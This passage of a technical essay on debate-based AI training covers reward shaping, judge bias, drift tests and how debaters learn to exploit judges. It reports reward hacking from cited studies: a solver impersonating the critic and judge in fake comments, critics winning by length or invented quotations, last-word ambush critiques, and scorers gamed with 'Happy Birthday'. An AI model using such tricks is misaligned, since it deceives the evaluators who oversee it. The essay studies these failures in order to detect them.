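The detective-story experiment also tested this kind of error. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early anchor for the judge's opinion. When pooled, the rewrites moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Length alone moved them by 11.1 points, but its interval, from −0.8 to 22.3, includes zero. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary long speeches may have a smaller effect.

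Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that stronger AI judges are less biased by length and position, but still somewhat biased. There is less evidence about bias towards confidence. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that agents with a dominant tone pull others towards weak conclusions, but it gives only example cases and does not measure the effect.

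The detective-story figures concern final judgments. If length sways the verdict as well as the running estimate, a long speech raises A's chance of winning. The estimate can then be a perfectly calibrated forecast of a biased verdict, and exact shaping preserves the incentive to write long speeches, whether debaters develop the habit unintentionally or learn to use it deliberately.

### A refutation that arrives a round later

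Measuring the change in the judge's estimate from one of A's turns to the next includes B's immediate reply, but some refutations take longer. Suppose the final estimate is the payoff and A can open with either a slogan or a technical premise. If A opens with the slogan, B's first reply misses its flaw and the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.65, but B finds the flaw in the second round and the debate ends at 0.40. If A opens with the premise, it seems obscure at first and the estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.40, but A's second speech builds on it and the debate ends at 0.80.

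With $p_1$ for the estimate after the first round and $p_2$ for the final one, the opening's weight is

$$(p_1 - p_0) + \lambda\,(p_2 - p_1) = (1 - \lambda)\,p_1 + \lambda\,p_2 - p_0.$$

The weight therefore combines the judge's first impression with the outcome. It equals $0.15 - 0.25\lambda$ for the slogan and $-0.10 + 0.40\lambda$ for the premise.

| λ | Slogan | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.15 | −0.10 |
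| 0.385 | +0.054 | +0.054 |
| 0.95 | −0.088 | +0.280 |
| 1 | −0.100 | +0.300 |

The premise has the higher weight when $-0.10 + 0.40\lambda > 0.15 - 0.25\lambda$, which means λ must be above 5/13, or about 0.385. Both weights are positive when λ is between 0.25 and 0.6, but making one opening more likely makes the other less likely, so training moves towards the one with the larger weight.

In general, if the worse opening leads by $d$ at first and the better one leads by $D$ at the end, λ must exceed $d/(d + D)$ for the better opening to be favored. Here $d$ is 0.25 and $D$ is 0.40, so the threshold is 5/13, or about 0.38. If the premise ended only 0.05 ahead, the threshold would be about 0.83. The threshold also rises if λ applies after every speech instead of every round. If both reversals come three speeches after the first impression, λ³ must exceed 5/13, so λ must be above about 0.73.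 A judge who forecast well would have reported 0.40 right after the slogan and 0.80 right after the premise, and the rewards would have favored the premise at any λ.

Even λ = 1 helps only if B refutes the slogan in some training debates. Suppose B finds the flaw in one debate in 1,000. The chance that B has found it at least once after 500 debates with the slogan is 39%. Until B does, the slogan keeps its lead and gets a reward of +0.15 at every λ.

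B's update has the same problem, because a policy-gradient update adds up contributions only from the speeches B made. A reply B never made contributes nothing, however strongly it would have moved the judge. Shaping only changes how credit is divided among the sampled speeches. With λ below 1, a weaker objection that moves the judge a little gets some credit, and with luck B may progress from there to the full refutation. A more dependable approach is to sample many more replies to the same opening, or to let a stronger model play B in some debates so that A at least faces the refutation.

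### How judges revise their estimates

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether people's estimates improve during a debate. Judges rated claims about COVID-19 as true or false and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. They then either followed a three-round debate between two copies of GPT-4o or heard a single copy argue for one answer, a format called consultancy. Judges could ask questions in both formats, and they rated the claim again afterwards. Each format had 448 sessions.

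| Format | Accuracy, before and after | Brier score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2%, 70.1% | 0.272, 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4%, 60.0% | 0.266, 0.335 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The average squared weight under exact shaping has the same form, with the verdict in place of the truth. If these estimates predicted verdicts as well as they predicted the truth, estimates made before a debate would be a slightly noisier baseline than a fixed 0.5, and estimates made after a debate would be slightly less noisy than 0.5. Estimates made after consultancy would be a much noisier baseline.

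Part of the poor scoring comes from the scale. If the number is a probability, a judge who is 30% confident in an answer should switch to the other one. But Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges whose initial confidence was 40% or less were right about half the time. A debate trainer should therefore ask for the probability that A wins rather than confidence in a choice. The comparison also slightly favors debate, because the researchers picked the debate judges from the consultancy judges who had engaged most thoughtfully.

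*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared people with AI judges. The questions were about ten little-known scientific developments. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, and each person judged only one exchange.

| Format | Accuracy, before and after | Average confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3%, 57.6% | 58.2%, 67.9% |
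| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3%, 48.8% | 57.4%, 73.4% |

A judge who learns something should usually move away from 50%, so rising confidence is a problem only if accuracy doesn't keep up. In debate, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 17 points at the start and 10 at the end. In consultancy, the gap grew from 6 points to 25. After a debate, 21% of people had switched from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong, while the switches in consultancy were about evenly split between the two directions.

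The human judges were overconfident, but their confidence was still informative. Among everyone who had read a debate, with or without a group discussion afterward, 61.3% were right, compared with 75% of those who reported a confidence of at least 85. An estimate like this exaggerates but still tends to rank stronger positions above weaker ones.

The AI judges, all much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, gave mixed results. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be chance, and lowered the small model Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also instructed some judges to start from a true or false belief about the general topic. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one.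 Some of this change may come from following instructions, since the judge was told to answer from the assigned perspective. A judge that moves further in the direction it already leaned gives the side that starts behind a negative reward on average.

A judge can also respond more to the presence of an objection than to its content. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a critic could agree or disagree with another model's solution to a coding or logic problem. In two of five model pairings, the judge checked the solution far less often after reading the critic, and treated disagreement itself as evidence. At λ = 0, such a judge rewards a critic for disagreeing whether or not the objection is correct.

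Better judges may have a milder form of the problem. In their June 2026 post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues report that one judge that benefited from debate had a recall (a measure of how many cases it classified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The questions that critics get wrong are probably harder, which explains some of the gap. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judges, so on these tasks, changes in the estimate after a rebuttal may contain little information about who is right.

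### Finding drift in the logs

A trainer can look for these errors in ordinary training debates. A calibrated estimate has no predictable drift, so its changes should average zero over any group of turns that the trainer could have picked out before the speeches were given. Role and turn number are known in advance, so the trainer can average the change over all of A's opening speeches, then over all of B's first replies, and so on up to the step from the last estimate to the verdict. If the changes on one turn have a standard deviation of 0.20, their average over 1,600 debates has a standard error of 0.005, and a drift of 0.02 would be four standard errors from zero.

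Speech length needs more care because nobody knows it until the debater has finished. Long rebuttals may raise the estimate because they really are better, but if the judge is calibrated, a speech's length doesn't predict how the estimate changes afterwards. The trainer should therefore group speeches by length and, for each group, average either the next change in the estimate or the verdict minus the estimate right after the speech. If the estimate tends to fall after A's long speeches, the judge overrated them.

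| Pattern in the averages | Likely error |
|---|---|
| No drift until the verdict, then the same shift at every level of the estimate | Constant offset |
| No drift until the verdict, then high estimates rise and low ones fall | Squeezed towards 0.5 |
| Each speech moves the estimate towards its speaker | Swing towards the last speaker |
| Long speeches gain, and later changes take the gain back | Liking for length |

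The slope test of He and colleagues also checks for entrenchment, by predicting each change in the estimate from its current value. The slope tracked accuracy when models reasoned alone about forecasting questions. A slope near zero went with a Brier score slightly better than guessing, and a slope of 0.04 went with a score worse than guessing.

Passing these tests shows only that the running estimate agrees with the eventual verdicts. A judge who always rules for the longer case can pass all of them. To detect that, the trainer needs some debates on questions with known answers.

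### Recalibrating as the debaters change

Once the pattern is clear, the trainer can fit a correction to past verdicts. A simple one is

$$\operatorname{logit}(p') = a + b\,\operatorname{logit}(p) + c\,\ell,$$

where $p'$ is the corrected estimate and ℓ is how many more words A has written than B. The trainer fits $a$, $b$ and $c$ separately after each turn, using logistic regression. The first term removes an offset or a swing, a value of $b$ above 1 stretches squeezed estimates, and a negative $c$ offsets a liking for length. The corrected number still depends only on the transcript, so it is as valid a potential as the original, provided the trainer stores it and uses it in both rewards.

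The correction goes out of date during training because the correct win probability depends on the debaters. After Alice's passport objection, her chance of winning was 0.47 when Bob knew about expedited service in 60% of debates. If training raises that share to 90%, her chance falls to 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.23. The judge and the transcript are the same, but a correction fitted to the old debates now gives an estimate that is 0.24 too high. A correction for speech length can go out of date in the same way, if long speeches contain more evidence early in training and more padding later.

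The trainer therefore has to repeat the drift test on fresh debates throughout training and refit the correction whenever the test fails. Fitting to only the latest debates makes the correction noisy, but including many older ones makes it out of date. The trainer also has to refit when changing judges, even to a later version of the same model. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive releases of MiniMax's models, and found a robust improvement only between the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models.

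Recalibration can't distinguish transcripts that match on every input it uses. If it uses only the judge's estimate, the turn and the word counts, a slogan and a sound argument of equal length on the same turn get the same corrected value whenever the judge's estimate after each is 0.65. The trainer still needs a high λ to tell them apart, since the difference shows only in the debates' outcomes.

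## When debaters learn to exploit the judge

A trainer can measure the errors a judge makes on its own and correct for them. This gets harder once the debaters start causing errors, because training reinforces any behavior that earns reward. Debaters can try to influence both the verdict and the win-probability estimates the judge gives before it.

### Why a bluff gains nothing by itself

Suppose A cites a theorem that doesn't exist, and the judge's estimate of A's chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.80. B then points out that the theorem is invented, and the estimate falls back to 0.50. With exact shaping, A gains 0.30 and then loses 0.30. If B misses the bluff but the judge recognizes it when ruling, A loses the 0.30 at the verdict, because the last reward is $z - 0.80$ instead of $z - 0.50$. The bluff raises A's expected total reward only if it makes the judge more likely to rule for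 A, and the increase is the same as it would be without shaping.

Exact shaping therefore doesn't make the verdict harder to exploit. If it speeds up learning, the debaters will also learn sooner how to trick the judge into ruling for them.

The argument assumes that the debaters can't see the estimates. If they could, debater A could try several kinds of claim and repeat whichever changed the judge's estimate most. That would give A information it lacked in the original game, so policy invariance wouldn't apply.

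Researchers have seen the same contrast when training single models. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that a model rewarded with a separate score for each reasoning step could earn a very high total by repeating unnecessary steps. One fix was to reward the difference between adjacent steps' scores, which caps the total. *SWE-MILE* (2026) uses differences of potentials to train software agents, so an agent that deliberately breaks working code and then repairs it gets a penalty before any reward for the repair.

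### Designs that make inflation pay

Several common changes to the reward break this cancellation. The table shows what A's bluff earns if B refutes it in the next speech.

| Design | Credit to A for the bluff |
|---|---|
| Exact shaping | 0 |
| Own-turn credit | +0.30 |
| λ = 0.5, applied after every speech | +0.15 |
| Negative changes clipped to zero | +0.30 |
| Debate ends when the estimate reaches 0.80 | A wins the debate |

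With own-turn credit and a low λ, the reward calculation is the same for a trick that exploits the judge as for an honest error that the judge later corrects. But a debater that has learned the trick can use it in every debate.

*SWE-MILE* credits each step with its own change plus a discounted sum of later changes. This works against an agent that breaks code and then repairs it, because the loss comes first and counts in full, while the later gain is discounted. With a bluff, the gain comes first, so the discount applies to the loss.

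Clipping negative changes lets debaters earn reward by bluffing, though it may seem to help those who try something new and fail. If A bluffs in each of four rounds and B refutes every bluff, A earns 1.20, more than the reward for winning. B also earns 1.20, so neither has a reason to stop. Clipping is also easier to exploit than own-turn credit, because A can gain reward without B's help by conceding points and taking them back.

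*SWE-MILE* also clips changes, but only to limit very large ones, and it penalizes losses more than it rewards gains. In a debate, this asymmetry would create the opposite problem. Suppose the trainer caps gains at 0.10 and losses at 0.20. A bluff and its refutation would together lower each debater's total reward by 0.10, so both would do better if neither said anything that moved the judge much.

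Ending a debate once the judge is confident saves compute, but it makes an intermediate estimate the verdict. A's invented theorem now wins the debate before B can reply, and exact shaping can't help because the bluff has changed the outcome. The trainer can reduce the problem by applying the rule only after the other side has answered. A could still look for bluffs that take two speeches to expose, so it would be worth letting a random tenth of these debates continue and counting how often the leader goes on to lose.

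### Training on the verdict alone

Training runs that rewarded only the verdict show how much exploitation a trainer should expect under exact shaping. In the most informative experiment, from Google DeepMind in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math problems, with a smaller, frozen judge. They compared training through debate between a solver, Alice, and a critic, Bob, with training Alice alone on the judge's rulings. They used the correct answers only for measurement, except in one comparison run that trained Alice directly on them.

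| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | Judge's performance during training |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% | Fell steadily |
| Debate | 74.7% | Stayed stable for much longer |
| Alice alone, rewarded for correct answers | 77.3% | No judge |

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the other two methods, or 45%. This fraction is uncertain because there was only one run with correct answers, and the four debate runs used different word limits and prompts. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. When Alice trained alone, her accuracy rose and then fell while her reward kept rising, so a trainer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop.

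A crude exploit also worked in the solo runs. Alice learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who wasn't taking part. In one solution, she gave a wrong answer, then added a fake comment from Bob saying he could find no flaws and another from the judge agreeing. The real judge accepted the answer. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such impersonations. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

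Debate mostly removed these habits from Alice's solutions but gave Bob some of his own. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without word limits, where Bob won through sheer length. They found similar results with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. Even with limits, Bob used bold text and capitals, and complained about ambiguities in the wording of problems. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end he rarely did, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions.

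Kenton and colleagues can tolerate some of this because they plan to deploy only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, a misleading critique matters only if it makes Alice's solutions worse.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic could learn to bring the judge to the right conclusion. They froze Alice and trained Bob, the critic, using the correct answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may be too noisy or too hard to persuade. If it is too hard to persuade, its running estimates will also barely move after a good critique, so the per-turn reward will do little to encourage good critiques.

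Tricks may also be easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth of its size, Alice's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than her ability to solve them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. A phrase that raises the judge's estimate on every question would earn a per-turn reward in every debate, but the right objection to a particular proof would earn one only in debates about that proof.

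### The critic that agreed first

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent 2026 project in which the critic did more damage. The project trained a 30-billion-parameter model to propose and criticize solutions to easier math problems. The weaker of its two judges was an 8-billion-parameter model. With that judge, debate produced more accurate proposals than training the proposer alone on the judge's rulings, but less accurate ones than training on correct answers. After about 50 training steps, the judge began to reject more and more correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotional language. The comparison of training methods used a single random seed.

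Proposals kept improving while the judge was getting worse. This is possible because the learner only needs good proposals to be rewarded more than bad ones. If the judge accepts 20% of correct proposals and 5% of wrong ones, correct proposals still get a higher reward on average.

In the longer format, the critic spoke before and after the proposer's rebuttal. It learned to say in its first speech that the proposal seemed correct, then declare it wrong in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. Critics also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' two-speech debates, so speaking last can't by itself explain why their judge performed better. Their critics had at most 150 words, while the other project allowed 768 tokens, or several hundred words. The shorter limit is a plausible explanation, but the projects also used different models and problems.

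Neither project used turn rewards, so their effect on this critic is hypothetical. The estimates below are invented. Each is the judge's probability that the proposal is correct, and the judge rejects the proposal in both debates. The own-turn rows leave out the reward of 1 for winning, which both critics receive.

| | Agrees, then attacks | Attacks twice |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after the proposal | 0.70 | 0.70 |
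| After the first critique | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| After the rebuttal | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| After the last critique | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Own-turn credit for the two critiques | −0.20 + 0.70 = +0.50 | +0.30 + 0.40 = +0.70 |
| Whole-path credit for the two critiques | −0.20 + 0.90 = +0.70 | +0.10 + 0.60 = +0.70 |

With whole-path credit, the two critics earn the same reward because both win. A critic gains from agreeing first only if doing so wins more often, which is also true without turn rewards. Exact shaping would therefore neither have caused this behavior nor prevented it.

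Under own-turn credit, the critic that agrees first gets 0.20 less, because the judge's estimate rises on the critic's own turn. But own-turn credit would favor a similar trick. If the critic says something empty at first and lets the proposer's rebuttal raise the estimate from 0.70 to 0.90, the critic gets the full +0.70 for its final attack and no penalty for the rise. Clipping negative changes would also remove the penalty for open agreement.

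A low λ also works against the critic that agrees first, because agreeing lowers its reward immediately and raises it only later. With whole-path credit, the first critique's weight is $-0.20 + 0.90\lambda$ for agreeing and $0.10 + 0.60\lambda$ for attacking, so attacking has the higher weight at every λ below 1. A low λ therefore favors tricks that work immediately over those that need preparation. All of these designs give a spurious final attack the same reward as a sound one that moves the judge just as far.

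### A run in which little was learned

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one as prover and one as estimator, on questions about long reading passages. The prover splits a claim into simpler ones, the estimator gives each a probability of being true, and the prover chooses one to split further. At the end, a stronger language model checks the last claim.

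Guan and Hou conclude that the agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Their measurements support uninformative play better. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative and its policy changed little during training, so there is little sign that it learned to exploit anything. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave every claim a probability near 0.5, and the prover's simpler claims were mostly unrelated to the original one.

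Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that scale isn't the only cause. But their evidence isn't enough to distinguish the effects of this mismatch from those of scale. They trained the 1-billion-parameter model for at most 100 rounds and updated the prover only every fifth round. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 rounds. The debates were shallow and the final checks were noisy. The models could not reliably produce coherent sub-claims, so we can learn little from this experiment about debaters that can.

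It does show that an equilibrium guarantee is of little use if training never gets near the equilibrium. Turn rewards based on such an estimator wouldn't have helped much either, because if every estimate is close to 0.5, every change before the verdict is close to zero, and exact shaping amounts to subtracting 0.5 from the verdict.

### Making the verdict harder to exploit

Word limits have the best evidence from actual training, but they only stop debaters from exploiting length. In the detective-story experiment of Liu and colleagues, early anchoring, fallacies and jargon each moved people's judgments by an estimated 7 to 9 percentage points, not much less than length did, although none of these effects was statistically significant on its own. A strict limit also prevents an honest critic from explaining a subtle error, so a trainer should set the limit as high as possible without letting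 length mislead the judge, and check it again after changing the judge.

Another round helps mainly when the judge is weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Bob then made up quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to the level of a two-speech debate with the normal judge. The reply made no difference with the normal judge.

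Tests without training give mixed results. Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Arcadia Alignment used the judge to pick the best of many sampled solutions, a rebuttal improved accuracy on coding problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. An extra speech also gives the last word to whoever makes it. Having both sides write their final statements at the same time would prevent the critic from saving an attack until nobody can answer it.

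A trainer could also leave the critic untrained. In Arcadia Alignment's coding tests, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy, and adding an ordinary prompted critic reversed the drop in accuracy. Selecting the strongest critiques as well made almost no difference. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, however, debates with a frozen critic did no better than having no critic. The results may differ because choosing among 20 samples puts much less pressure on a critic than a long training run, which gives Alice time to learn what a fixed critic misses.

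Using several judges should help if they have different weaknesses. If a trick raises one judge's estimate by 0.30 and doesn't affect two others, the average, which is also a valid potential, rises by only 0.10. But copies of one model are likely to share its weaknesses. Carro and colleagues found that when votes were weighted by confidence, the accuracy of groups of people rose from 45.8% before a debate to 65.3% after it. For AI judges, no way of combining votes significantly improved on their accuracy before the debate, and increasing the panel from three to seven didn't help.

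Discussion among AI judges raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven drawn from different models. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view, whether or not it was right. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting among different models, which would take the least compute in training. They also didn't train debaters against any panel, so it's unknown how long a mixed panel would resist exploitation.

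The most direct protection is to include questions with known answers, where a debate trainer could base the verdict on the truth. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to get high scores from an automatic scorer of reasoning steps with replies such as "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Adding a reward for verifiably correct answers fixed this, but a run that doubled the weight of the reasoning scores still collapsed after 365 training steps. In debate, including known answers helps on other questions only if debaters can't tell which questions have them, or if debaters learn habits that carry over. For questions without known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger model that takes no part in training as a stand-in for the truth.

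### When reward rises and accuracy falls

The clearest sign that debaters are exploiting the judge is that their reward rises while the judge's accuracy falls. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) shows a similar pattern in agents trained on a model's step-by-step scores. On held-out tasks, the scores kept rising after the agents' success rate began to fall.

The trainer has to track each role's average reward separately. With exact shaping, the two debaters' rewards add up to a constant, so their combined average can't rise however badly they mislead the judge. Even the separate averages can stay flat if both sides learn tricks at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore also had each player debate earlier and later versions of its opponent. Alice kept improving against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training. Such matches show that a player is getting better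 at winning, but not whether it wins honestly.

To detect this exploitation, the trainer needs debates with known answers and should count two kinds of mistake separately. A solver that exploits the judge gets wrong answers accepted, and a critic that exploits it gets correct answers rejected. Before any training, the first kind is usually more common. In 14 of the 20 conditions that Elasky and colleagues examined, at least 70% of the judge's errors were wrong answers it accepted. A trainer who watches only for accepted wrong answers would miss a critic like the one that learned to argue against every answer.

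The sample has to be large enough to show a gradual decline in the judge's accuracy. If the judge is right about 80% of the time, accuracy measured over 200 debates has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so a real drop of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. With 1,600 debates, the standard error is 1 point.

The same debates can show whether the debaters are exploiting only the judge's running estimates or its verdicts as well. If the running estimates become less accurate but the verdicts don't, the debaters are misleading the judge only temporarily. Exact shaping is then still safe, although the updates may get noisier. A trainer using a low λ should raise it. If the verdicts become less accurate too, changing the turn rewards won't fix the problem. The trainer has to go back to an earlier version of the debaters and change the judge or the rules of the debate before continuing.
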